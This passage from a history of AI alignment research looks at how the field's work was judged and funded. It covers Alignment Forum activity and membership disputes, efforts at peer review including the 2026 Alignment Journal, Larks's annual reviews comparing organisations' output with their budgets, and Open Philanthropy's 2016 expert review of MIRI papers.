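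The builders also asked them how much they expected to write, and their answers added up to 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day. As the site approached its third anniversary in 2021, the team reported totals of about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. The comparison below is based on the 1,096 days in the three years from launch.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast per day | 0.99 | 3.2 |
| Forecast over 1,096 days | about 1,085 | about 3,500 |
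| Total given in 2021 | about 2,000 | about 9,000 |
| Implied rate per day | about 1.8 | about 8.2 |

On these figures, people wrote nearly twice as many posts and more than two and a half times as many comments as forecast. Higher totals were to be expected, because the 34 respondents had predicted only their own contributions and the totals came from several hundred people.

The totals may also include writing from before the launch. The builders arranged with MIRI to import everything from the old forum, and LaVictoire's 2015 welcome post is on the Alignment Forum today. They had also copied over some LessWrong posts for the beta. In 2021 they wrote that researchers had contributed the 2,000 posts since the launch, which should exclude the imports, but whoever counted them may have used the number of posts in the database. The original forecast would be right only if more than 900 of the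 2,000 were old posts. To supply that many, MIRI's forum would have needed four or five posts a week throughout its existence. That seems a lot for such a specialised site, so the Alignment Forum was probably busier than its first users expected, though the published totals are not enough to work out by how much.

### Whether votes and comments amounted to peer review

Journal referees agree to read a paper closely and must give reasons for their judgment, but nobody on the Alignment Forum had to do either. A vote takes a second, and readers cannot tell from the score whether the voters checked a proof, liked the question or recognised the author.

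In 2021 the builders named three of the most highly rated posts: *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of the MIRI series; *What failure looks like*, Christiano's essay on how AI could go badly wrong; and *Are we in an AI overhang?*, which argued that progress might speed up sharply if companies spent much more on existing methods. Many researchers could follow all three and had reason to care about them. A correct but difficult theorem would be unlikely to get as many votes, because fewer people could judge it. The third essay is also a forecast, which suggests that the first users' answers were a poor guide to what people would enjoy reading.

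Comments could in principle do what votes did not. The stated totals average 4.5 comments per post, some of them presumably authors' own replies, but the comments were spread unevenly. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote that he got no feedback at all on his posts "99% of the time", but always got useful remarks when he shared a draft privately as a Google document. He therefore published on the Alignment Forum only after getting all the feedback he could elsewhere. He felt bad about this policy because a newcomer without a network of colleagues could not do the same.

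Shimi found it hard to ask people to comment on a post after it was up. The researchers whose opinions he wanted read the site regularly, so a request would have felt like complaining that they had not already responded. He also could not know whether they had skipped the post, found it dull or meant to reply later. Someone suggested sending them the link as soon as he published a post, but Shimi thought this would still feel pushy.

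His explanation for the silence was that people give careful feedback when they feel obliged to. That same week, he himself had spent a couple of hours on detailed comments for a colleague's 25-page private document, but he had posted no decent feedback on the Alignment Forum for some time. The main weakness of the builders' plan was probably that it made responding to research in public easy, but the most useful criticism still took place in private, where other readers could not learn from it.

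### Attempts at fuller judgement

In November 2017, before the Alignment Forum existed, Vladimir Slepnev set up the AI Alignment Prize with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Christiano to pay for good informal work. Slepnev had also given the initial push for MIRI's forum. They planned to give away $5,000, but after receiving more than 40 entries in two months, they raised the sum to $15,000 and divided it among six winners. Garrabrant took the first prize for a post that classified the ways a measure stops being useful once someone tries to maximise it. The organisers ran further rounds in 2018. Prize judges have to compare the entries, which voters need not do, but readers learn much less about the entries that did not win.

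LessWrong also began holding a yearly review in which users nominated older posts, reviewed them and voted. Alignment Forum posts were eligible because they all also appeared on LessWrong. A good review was supposed to place the post in a broader conversation, describe its contributions, strengths and flaws, and point to further work. Reviewers had hindsight, which referees of new papers lack, but there were too few reviewers. Halfway through the second year's review, users had nominated 121 posts and written 51 reviews, compared with 118 the year before, according to *Review Voting Thread*. The organisers had to ask readers which posts they most wanted reviewed.

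Shimi tried a more direct remedy in 2021. He, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret started writing in-depth reviews of posts, published as *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, to learn what peer review in alignment should look like. They were volunteers without official status, though members of the LessWrong team supported them. For the first two reviews, they asked people which work to review, then invited everyone to suggest more. They welcomed agendas, proposals and posts about particular risks, but not surveys or podcast transcripts.

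Many respondents suggested their own posts. One wanted an outside opinion on his rebuttal of an argument that, he said, many researchers still cited with approval. If he was right, the field had been relying on a bad argument and the votes had not exposed it. He also suggested reviewing the posts with the most karma first, because mistakes in popular posts do more damage. Another contributor liked the site's tolerance for half-finished ideas and did not want harsh criticism to become normal. He asked for a way to announce that a piece was finished and that readers should now try to refute it. A third worried that public reviews would hurt some authors and discourage them from writing.

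Shimi planned to make reviews routine in two stages. In the first, any author could request the kind of comments a colleague would make on a draft, and volunteers would each provide them at a set frequency, perhaps once a week. Authors with no feedback or no contacts would get priority. In the second, the site would add formal peer review, and administrators would tag posts that passed. The first stage was more urgent to him because he could wait for the prestige of peer review but not for feedback.

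In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a member of the LessWrong team wrote that many people, including Shah, wished the field had more of a review process. The team member had held off on creating anything official, both because researchers had no settled standards of quality and for lack of time to maintain it properly.

### Who got in

The sharpest criticism of the membership rules came in spring 2021 from a doctoral student who worked on interpretability. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the student reported applying three times without an answer. Meanwhile, the student and Owen Shen, already a member, had written a review of interpretability research that summarized 70 papers. Shen had to publish it from his own account, and the student was listed as a co-author but could not reply to comments on it.

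The student thought the site was losing useful contributors. The student also thought that other academics, many of whom already considered AI safety a collection of fringe beliefs, would take the field less seriously if they found out how the site worked. Someone would have to tell them that they could discuss safety research only by posting on a site about rationality and waiting for somebody to promote them. MIRI had tried to avoid much the same embarrassment in 2015.

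One of the administrators apologised, promised to fix the software fault that had kept the co-author from posting, and defended the rest. Almost every researcher the team had consulted before the launch had refused to take part in an open forum, because the quality of open forums is usually low. The administrator explained the link to LessWrong by saying that earlier alignment forums had mostly failed to attract enough people, and that many of the researchers the team wanted already read LessWrong. An outsider could post there and get a reply the same day, which is easier than submitting to a journal. The administrator compared members to journal editors, since every member could promote other people's work. The team used the application form only to gather information for occasional rounds of invitations, though the student had reasonably expected a reply.

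Shah agreed with much of this but did not think academics would see it that way. He considered the site closer to researchers' conversations at a conference, which are usually private, than to the published proceedings. An outsider would still compare it with journals, to which anyone can submit a paper. The student's review was very similar to a survey a journal might publish.

The comparison with editors also fit few members. One was surprised by it, having promoted a few comments over the years but never anyone else's post, and the administrator then acknowledged that a few people did nearly all the promoting. The site had 50 to 100 members and several hundred contributors, so most of the people whose work appeared there were not members, and a handful of volunteers had probably promoted the work of most of them. One LessWrong writer found the choice of his own posts so arbitrary that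 he asked for either more control over it or the removal of all of them, so that readers would not get a false impression of his work.

The administrator also told the student that the team had considered the case and decided the student's record was not yet good enough. But the administrator acknowledged that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability, because researchers could publish it in ordinary computer science venues and much of it had escaped the moderators' notice. A topic could therefore be scarce on the site because its researchers could publish elsewhere, which matters for anyone who analyses the text of the site's posts to find out what alignment researchers were working on.

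The student asked the team to give at least a one-sentence explanation when it rejected a submission. The administrator at first thought that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff, but later agreed to try a queue. From August 2021, anyone could submit a post or comment directly to the Alignment Forum and get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. The piece appeared on LessWrong while it awaited a decision. Membership remained as hard to get as before, and the forum's builders warned that even people doing excellent alignment work for a living might not qualify.

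When the Alignment Forum launched, its team described the aim as a single online hub for all ideas in the field. A team member later wrote that the site was never meant to be the central place for all discussion of alignment, and that they somewhat wished researchers had another forum to go to.

### A journal after all

In 2026 a group of researchers announced the Alignment Journal, although the Alignment Forum's builders had decided against creating a journal. Its two managing editors are Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay. Riedel had co-written the 2020 bibliographic database, which counted forum posts as web content, separate from papers. MacKinlay formerly worked at Australia's national science agency. In the first announcement on the journal's blog, they described peer review as a public good that researchers supply too little of because they gain so little from it. They wanted to publish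 work that deserves closer checking than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted by a machine learning conference, for example because it does not improve a score on a standard benchmark.

Their opinion of online forums was close to Shimi's. In a later post on the Alignment Journal's plans, they called the feedback there "extremely uneven and illegible", and thought that only the most popular pieces received deep expert review. They propose to address the problem of obligation he raised by paying reviewers. In one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered in two weeks, would earn $1,200. The reviewer could earn another $300 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's strengths and weaknesses and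 to who should read it. Readers would learn more from this than from a karma score or from knowing only that the paper was accepted.

The organisers had tested both ideas on the proceedings of a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY, for about $850 per paper. They had worried that authors would quarrel with reviewers over the abstracts, but found very little conflict. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer later questions, so the payments may need to cover the whole exchange.

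By September 2026 the Alignment Journal had eight senior editors, seven advisers, including Christiano, and first-year funding from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It was inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. To be accepted, a paper must be correct, add to people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read at that moment. The editors welcome negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain the failure. They will reject agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Much of the informal discussion that the Alignment Forum's first users wanted will therefore still need a forum.

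Paying reviewers does not increase the number of people who understand the work, though it may encourage closer reading. Riedel and MacKinlay hope to find more reviewers in neighbouring disciplines, and intend to announce submissions publicly so that interested researchers can volunteer. They admit that editors might favour friends when deciding how much to pay, and that the project could fail and become a bottleneck for people chasing status.

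## The Larks reviews: comparing each organisation's output with its budget

Karma scores and referees' reports concern single pieces of work, but a donor usually has to choose an organisation. To help with that choice, the pseudonymous Larks wrote six annual reviews, from 2016 to 2021. For each one, Larks read what the organisations had produced that year and compared it with their spending.

The purpose hardly changed over the series. Larks wrote the *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* to give potential donors a better understanding of the field, and stated the same aim almost word for word in 2020 and 2021. Larks also intended the last review for people who had ignored the field all year, and hoped that after reading it and following the links they would be about as well informed as anyone could be without interviewing researchers.

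### How Larks put a review together

Larks sorted the year's papers and posts by organisation, using the first author's affiliation when several had contributed. Larks wrote a paragraph of summary and comment on most pieces, and also emailed the organisations a few simple questions about their finances and, in later years, about who had joined or left. The organisations were much more willing to mention arrivals than departures.

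The reviewing work grew quickly. Larks showed drafts to ten organisations in 2018, 13 in 2020 and at least 22 in 2021. The 2021 review had sections on 31 organisations, eight of which mainly funded or supported other people's work. It covered December 2020 to November 2021 because Larks wrote it before the end of the year. Larks also tagged each piece by topic.

Larks wanted a sense of each organisation's average cost-effectiveness, meaning how much good research it produced for its money. The crudest estimate is spending divided by the number of papers, which the table below gives for five organisations in 2021. An "entry" is a paragraph Larks wrote about a work or series of works under the organisation's own heading.

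| | Entries | Spending in 2021 | Spending per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 6 | $240,000 | $40,000 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | 6 | $415,000 | about $69,000 |
| CHAI | 12 | $1,250,000 | about $104,000 |
| Ought | 1 | $1,400,000 | $1,400,000 |
| MIRI | 4 | about $7,500,000 | about $1,900,000 |

These figures are useless for ranking the organisations, because they don't measure the same thing in each case. MIRI kept most of its research private, and Ought was concentrating on a piece of software. Larks covered only a sample of CHAI's papers, while GCRI's six entries included a statement condemning the attack on the US Capitol. Larks therefore used judgement to weigh output against budget, and in 2018 admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

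The comparison worked best when two organisations were similar, as GCRI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) were. In 2018 Larks was not sure that GCRI had produced less than CSER, and GCRI's budget was far smaller, so GCRI looked like the better use of a donation.

Larks also asked whether someone else would have done the work anyway. MIRI's mathematics did well on this test because hardly anyone else would have attempted it. Research that made AI systems more powerful as well as safer counted for less. In 2021 Larks read OpenAI's paper on a model that writes computer code. When a programmer gave the model bad code, it continued in the same style. Larks saw a possible lesson for safety in this, but the paper as a whole seemed to Larks more about increasing what AI could do.

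### What readers learned about a paper

One of the more detailed 2021 entries covers *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. The paper describes a program that learns to imitate a human teacher without a separate training period. The program keeps a list of the most plausible models of the teacher, and takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns to it.

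Suppose two models remain and there are two possible actions. One model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the other gives each 50%. The program takes the first action half the time and the second 30% of the time. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks the teacher what to do. It asks often at first, when the models' predictions differ a great deal, and less as the evidence rules models out. If the true model of the teacher is on the list, the program cannot take a disastrous action more often than the teacher would.

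Larks explained the method and the guarantee in a few sentences, then cautioned that the program might take a very long time to narrow down its list and that the true model might not be on the list at all. Despite these doubts, and although the paper did not mention mesa-optimisers, Larks thought it was excellent.

Larks disclosed in 2018, 2020 and 2021 that they had not generally checked the papers' proofs and had trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. Donors therefore got an intelligent reader's opinion of whether a result would matter if it was true, which is useful but provides much less assurance than a referee's report.

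Many entries were shorter, and some were a single sentence describing the paper. Larks admitted not understanding one step of a proposal by Christiano. They also had not read all of the interpretability review whose co-author could not answer comments on the Alignment Forum, and called the review "ridiculously comprehensive".

Larks was more confident with arguments in ordinary prose. In a 2021 post, Andrew Critch described how competition among AI-run companies could end in human extinction even if each AI was aligned. The economics puzzled Larks, who worked in investment, because fierce competition normally benefits customers, and firms with thin margins could not afford to fortify themselves or to antagonise the people their products had made rich. The scenario made sense to Larks only if property rights were insecure, in which case the remedy might be something like a carbon tax.

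Few of the technical entries contain an objection as substantial as this. Larks called it something of a paradox that wordy pieces were much easier for a non-expert to evaluate, but technical ones were much more valuable. The reviews are therefore most critical of the work that Larks considered less valuable.

### How long the money would last

A productive organisation may have no use for another donation. To get a sense of urgency, Larks estimated each organisation's runway:

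runway = (cash + pledged funding) ÷ next year's planned budget

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which provides university research groups with services such as hiring, had $2.4 million in 2021 and planned to spend $2.0 million in 2022, so its runway was 1.2 years. The table gives the same calculation for six other organisations. The last column divides each organisation's funds by its 2021 spending instead of its planned spending. 80,000 Hours gives careers advice, and AI Safety Support coached people new to the field.

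| | Cash and pledges | Planned for 2022 | Runway in years | Runway at 2021 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $0.34m | $0.65m | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| AI Safety Support | $0.44m | $0.65m | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| BERI | $2.4m | $2.0m | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| GCRI | $0.60m | $0.35m | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | $6.6m | $3.6m | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| MIRI | $30m | $6m | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| CHAI | $11m | $1.75m | 6.3 | 8.8 |

Larks gave 5.2 years for MIRI and 6.2 for CHAI, presumably because the organisations had supplied more exact figures.

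AI Safety Support spent $170,000 in 2021 and wanted to spend nearly four times as much the next year. The first runway column, based on the planned budget, gives it 0.7 years, while the second, based on 2021 spending, gives it two and a half. The lower figure reflected planned growth, not a risk of closure, so the question for donors was whether the organisation should grow. Larks warned that the figures were "suggestive only".

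The runway calculation made little sense for some organisations. The Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, had to fund employees several years in advance, so it did not consider runway meaningful. CSER's grants all had fixed end dates. FHI could not share its finances in 2021 because Oxford University had apparently banned it from raising funds. Larks did not know why, and said this made it very difficult to investigate FHI properly. In 2018 Larks had also used a different formula, subtracting committed funding from the next year's budget before dividing, so the early runways are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

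Larks thought that charities usually wanted larger reserves than donors should give them. Money held in reserve could fund research elsewhere, and an organisation that does not need donors can more easily disregard their views. In 2018 Larks considered a year's reserves enough, since a charity would have that year to raise more. By 2020 Larks had raised the limit to about 18 months.

In the 2018 review, Larks also considered what would happen if a charity insisted on larger reserves than its donors thought necessary. It might cut its activities to make its savings last, but donors would then decide that a smaller organisation needed less, and it would have to cut again. Eventually the charity would have no budget, and its donations would go to groups that spent them faster. Larks was content with that outcome. But the argument depends on research being able to stop and start without much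 loss, and a researcher considering a move to Berkeley or Oxford might reasonably want more than a year's security.

### Where Larks gave

Larks ended each year's review with a personal decision, and in at least the 2018, 2020 and 2021 reviews wrote it in rot13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so that "MIRI" becomes "ZVEV". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying the cipher again restores the original, and anyone could decode the passage in seconds. Larks only wanted to keep readers from accidentally seeing the decision before they had reached their own.

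The decoded choices are below. Those for 2016, 2017 and 2019 come from what Larks wrote in later reviews about past donations, and may be incomplete.

| Review | Where Larks gave or planned to give | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | MIRI; also GCRI in at least one earlier year | MIRI's work was groundbreaking and hard to replace |
| 2018 | CHAI, GCRI and individual researchers | CHAI's papers were good and numerous; GCRI did a lot on a small budget |
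| 2019 | The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects | Larks still liked it in 2020 as a way to reach small projects |
| 2020 | CHAI, the Long-Term Future Fund and probably BERI | CHAI could use more money than other leading technical groups; BERI could strengthen academic research |
| 2021 | The Long-Term Future Fund, with BERI probably second | The fund's support for independent researchers was extremely valuable |

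The sharpest change came in 2018, when Larks, who had supported MIRI for many years, declined to do so after it stopped publishing most of its results. MIRI also had large reserves and a bigger budget than almost any other organisation. Larks was "torn" about Ought, but thought it needed the money slightly less than some others did.

The individual researchers were to receive payments for useful work they had already done, with no application form and no conditions. Larks disliked a system in which people either had a job or had nothing, and in which funders paid in advance for uncertain results.

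By 2021, comparing output with budget had little effect on which organisations Larks chose. The five papers Larks called excellent that year came from FHI, MIRI, CSER, OpenAI and the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but Larks chose none of them. Many of the best research groups were companies or already had enough money, and others disclosed too little for Larks to evaluate them. The Long-Term Future Fund and BERI mainly helped other people do research, so Larks could not judge either by its papers.

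This follows from the difference between average and marginal value. An organisation can produce superb research for its budget and still produce nothing more with another thousand dollars. The literature review measured average value, but donors needed to know the marginal value, and the best-funded groups were increasingly the ones with the best papers. One reader pointed out in 2021 that larger funders would still have liked to know which research organisation Larks would pick if funds and support organisations were excluded. The reader wanted a ranking, or at least to know which organisations were good enough to fund.

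### Whether Larks kept to the stated principles

Larks judged organisations by principles that mostly stayed the same from year to year. One was to focus on papers more than outreach, because interest in AI safety had grown a great deal but nobody could tell whose outreach deserved the credit. Larks also believed that the field would advance by persuading AI researchers. Interesting problems would draw people in, and solving them would bring prestige, which would attract more people. The choices of 2018 largely fit this reasoning, while those of 2021 depended on other kinds of evidence.

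Larks meant to give track records more weight than personal acquaintance. Many funders looked for a brilliant individual who "gets it", as Larks put it, which could lead them to overpay persuasive talkers and their own friends. A start-up gets its first money from people who know the founders, and the public invests later, when there are results to look at. Larks thought a new charity should likewise rely on donors who know it well.

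That is sensible advice for strangers, but in 2018 Larks listed personal friends at ten organisations, including MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and suggested that readers worried about bias give extra weight to the groups where Larks had none. Larks donated that year to GCRI, where they had no real friends, which counts against simple favouritism. But acquaintance still had some influence. In 2020 Larks's one concern about BERI was that they knew very little about its new leader, having known its founder well. In 2021 Larks knew two of the Long-Term Future Fund's four managers reasonably well and expected them to make good grants.

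MIRI's work was harder to judge. Larks's 2017 review described it as technical and abstract, and said that it demanded considerable belief in MIRI's long-term vision. Because the work was rarely useful in the short term, outsiders could hardly assess its quality, so even a long record gave them little protection against misplaced trust. When MIRI announced in 2016 that it would move closer to machine learning, Larks also thought this was a mistake, though by the next year the change looked smaller than expected.

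Larks preferred public information to private information because readers could check it, and because relying on inside information tends to favour whoever is socially close. This meant missing a great deal of discussion that took place in private documents. In 2021, though, Larks criticised the Long-Term Future Fund at length for telling donors too little, then gave to it partly because what the managers had shared privately was adequate. The decision may well have been right, but a reader who followed Larks's advice and relied on public sources could not have reached it on the same evidence.

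Larks was sceptical about government policy throughout the reviews. Civil servants make technical policy in consultation with outside experts, so Larks expected nothing useful to happen until leading AI researchers agreed that it should. Larks also thought campaigns for regulation might turn researchers against safety by making them see it as a burden to evade. In Larks's view, the nuclear industry was the only case in which scientists had accepted strict safety rules fairly happily, and many of the people who first raised concerns there were scientists themselves. Larks thought campaigning among the general public was probably harmful on balance.

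Larks still praised good work on policy. One of the five excellent papers of 2021, by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examined whether agreements among AI companies to cooperate on safety would break European competition law. It argued that OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence, and to start assisting it, might be illegal. Larks found the detailed arguments more worrying than the paper's optimistic conclusion.

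A reader of the same review thought that the field neglected policy, and that researchers seemed to expect one group to build a single friendly AI that everybody would then use. The reader saw almost nothing on government policy outside one organisation. That was an exaggeration, since the section on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had six entries tagged as policy. But Larks described the centre as focused mainly on near-term issues. It is harder to dismiss the reader's narrower complaint that hardly anyone was studying what governments could do to prevent an AI takeover.

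Larks also gave little weight to near-term issues such as driverless cars, unemployment and biased algorithms. Larks argued that carmakers had their own good reasons to prevent crashes, that technology had always destroyed some jobs and created others, and that an AI able to do practically every job would raise the more urgent question of survival. Some people defended near-term work as a way to introduce newcomers to the larger risks. Larks found this slightly dishonest and thought it would put off anyone who could see that the near-term worries were weak.

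These views affected the reviews. When Stephen Cave and colleagues discussed ethical problems with using AI against Covid-19, Larks replied that an app which could diagnose the disease from a cough might save lives, and should not be banned because some people lacked smartphones. A reader of the 2020 review suggested adding ethical guidelines from professional bodies and governments, and cited a count of more than 70 sets of principles. Larks would presumably have considered most of them irrelevant. Someone who cares more about fairness in present systems can use Larks's summaries of this work but has reason to discount the verdicts.

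Finally, Larks was uneasy about the custom of ignoring weak research, which saves effort and avoids offence but leaves each reader to discover separately that a paper is poor. Several times, Larks had seen people they respected take seriously work that seemed clearly pointless. At other times, Larks had admired a piece, learned only by chance that other people thought it very bad, and been persuaded that they were right. Poor work could also use up funding and put good researchers off the field.

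Larks nevertheless decided to keep following the custom, because they disliked acting alone and, by their own account, disliked conflict. They followed it less strictly than Shah did in the public newsletter. In the 2021 review, Larks called one paper on governance "heavy on buzz words" and said that another, on the effects of AI on jobs, was wrong to ask engineers to manage the economy. Both papers are non-technical. Larks may have said nothing about a technical paper out of politeness, for lack of time, or because they could not tell whether it was any good.

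### What the organisations would have funded

In 2021 Larks tried a new source of evidence by asking each organisation which other one it would be most excited to see funded. People who work in a field often know whose research is good and who is pleasant but ineffective, but they rarely write this down.

The Long-Term Future Fund won easily. The general suggestion to "fund something that seems underfunded" came a distant second. Larks published no vote totals, and some organisations declined to name anyone. Larks thought more might have answered if they had known from the start that the results would appear only in aggregate.

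Larks recognised that the question favoured well-known organisations at the centre of the community, and that groups with closer social ties to Larks were probably more willing to reply. Some might also have hoped for grants from the fund, but Larks thought this unlikely to matter much because any one organisation could expect only a small share of the extra money.

A simpler bias may be that naming a fund let respondents leave the difficult choice to somebody else and avoid admitting that a competitor deserved the money. The poll is decent evidence that people in the field trusted the fund's managers, but it provides very little evidence about which research they admired. Larks also saw the answers before choosing the same fund, so the two judgements are not independent.

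### Objections and corrections

One reader noticed that in both 2020 and 2021 Larks had left out infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. MIRI had named it one of its two most interesting pieces of public work in 2020. Larks replied that it did seem connected with MIRI, so perhaps belonged in the review, and that they might add it if they had time.

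The omission probably had more to do with how Larks arranged the reviews than with their opinion of the theory. Larks first read research that was relevant to donating to a particular organisation, and left other research until last. In 2018 they had mentioned an earlier research agenda of Kosoy's as a worthy contribution that they had not had time to review. Under this arrangement, work by independent or loosely affiliated researchers was likely to go unreviewed.

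The reviews understated the output of prolific organisations, and CHAI's most of all. Larks explained that if a small group produced a single report, the review would cover all of its work, but for CHAI it could include only the pieces that seemed most interesting. The missing papers were probably less important than the ones Larks chose, because academic groups also produce more work with little relevance to long-term safety. Larks still donated to CHAI in 2018 and planned to do so again in 2020.

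Larks's mild preference for organisations outside the San Francisco Bay Area caused more argument. Larks considered the area extremely expensive and dysfunctional, and suspected funders of favouring whatever was close to them. A commenter replied that the preference could now be tested by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind in London, or CHAI with groups at Oxford. So many people had moved between these places that the comparison should be informative. The commenter added that the Bay Area had by far the world's best record of producing technology companies.

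Larks doubted that such a small, messy sample would show much. More importantly, location is useful only as a clue to what can't be observed, and the reviews had already examined each organisation's research directly. Larks also believed that they had given more to Bay Area organisations than to others. The decoded choices give some support to this, since MIRI and CHAI are both in Berkeley and BERI started there. The commenter accepted most of this and asked only how much the preference would count against a new organisation with no research to examine yet.

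The most damaging problem was the unspecified conflicts of interest in the last review. In 2018 Larks had disclosed a summer fellowship at MIRI and an unsuccessful or abandoned job application to FHI, and in 2020 some contract work that their wife had done for Open Philanthropy. In 2021 Larks announced many new conflicts, but another ethical obligation prevented them from disclosing these individually, so readers had to assume that there might be a conflict with any organisation in the review.

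One commenter objected that readers learn nothing from a warning about everybody, and suggested labelling each conflict as mild or more serious. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and had done something similar in an earlier draft. But the obligation made it difficult to reveal even that a conflict existed with a particular organisation. Larks repeated in the coded passage that the donation was not a recommendation. Readers could still use the summaries and check the arguments, but they could no longer tell how far to trust the overall judgement.

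The comments also corrected many small errors. Readers told Larks that one paper's first author had been an intern at CHAI, that a series of MIRI workshops had not been held since early 2020, and that a description of who ran one fund was out of date. AI Impacts pointed out in 2020 that it had made a page listing the year's work, because outsiders found it hard to see what was new on its constantly changing wiki.

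In another exchange, a reader asked what Ought's new research assistant, Elicit, had to do with alignment. One of Ought's founders answered that a powerful system can be trained either on the final result or by breaking the task into steps that people can understand, and that the second approach might be safer if it could be made to work equally well. Elicit was a test of that approach. To answer a scientific question, it would list smaller questions, find papers on each, answer them from the abstracts, and combine the answers. Larks's review described the software in only one sentence and tagged Ought's only listed paper as capabilities research.

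### Why nobody wrote a seventh

Larks published no review for 2022. In the 2021 edition, Larks wrote that the work was becoming harder to sustain, because there was more to cover each year and less time to do it, and a growing share of that time went on collecting scattered information instead of thinking. Larks advertised for a research assistant to email organisations, search their websites and fill in a spreadsheet. This strain and the conflicts of interest probably explain why the series ended.

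A reader later asked for an update, saying that newer overviews of technical research were very good but did not directly show donors where their money would do the most good. The same is true of the "shallow reviews" of AI safety that other writers have published since 2023. These group work by research agenda, so readers can see everyone who is trying a given approach, and they do not end with the writer's own choice of charity.

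## How grantmakers judged alignment organisations

Larks relied mainly on published work, but a large grantmaker could also pay experts to review it and ask the researchers to explain it at length. Open Philanthropy did both for MIRI in 2016 and published much of what it learned. Open Philanthropy explained that it and others had found MIRI hard to assess and that many donors would want a frank opinion.

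### Twelve reviewers and five results

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to get a better idea of what one more employee might contribute. All five results were in agent foundations. Four were about probabilities for unproved mathematical statements, and the other was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

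Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided the four written papers among themselves, with two reviewing each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the remaining result, on logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so it presented it only to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers and grantmakers then met for a day to compare impressions.

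Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the outside reviewers whether the work was sound, new, difficult and significant for the theory of reasoning. He asked the advisers how far it advanced MIRI's own agenda and whether more of it would reduce the risk from AI. The question form in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) also included a question about how long someone else, such as a graduate student in the reviewer's department, would need to make comparable progress.

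Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper did best. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe, and the new version must later do the same for its own successor. Gödel showed that a powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply trust every proof its own logic produces. Fallenstein and Kumar's software uses a limited number of layers of trust. A version that can approve n generations of successors may install one that can approve n − 1, and n can be arbitrarily large, assuming that large enough infinite sets exist. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

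### What MIRI predicted

Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reviews before they came in. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, gave rough probabilities that outside reviewers would consider each paper bad, middling or good. He published these forecasts with his replies to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Reception |
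|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | The outside reviewer called it an important milestone |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One outside reviewer was unexcited by the problems but liked the general area; the other was not very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One outside reviewer found gaps in the proofs; the other thought it added very little |
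| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |

Soares was right that most of the work would not impress people. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect. The reviewer who found gaps in the proof did not quite call the result incorrect, and suspected the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

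Soares agreed that neither of the two middle papers was very interesting by itself. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1, even if nobody knows which is true. The paper on delays is about learning from patterns. For example, a reasoner that has seen many digits of π should consider a distant digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3. MIRI had found that the simple methods for these two tasks did not work together. Its attempts to combine them led to logical induction, but the outside reviewers had only the separate papers.

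Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky had told Open Philanthropy that progress in AI safety mostly meant getting clear about a problem, and that the ideas eventually used in a safe AI would probably be very simple. He said a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that". If he was right, reviewers could not reliably judge a result's value by how hard it was to obtain. But someone whose results really were trivial could offer the same defence.

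MIRI warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged this warning. One critic found this worrying because it implied that even experts in the relevant subjects could not be expected to recognise the value of MIRI's work. The only better test Open Philanthropy could offer was talking at length with MIRI and other researchers, which it was already doing.

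### A grant in spite of the reviews

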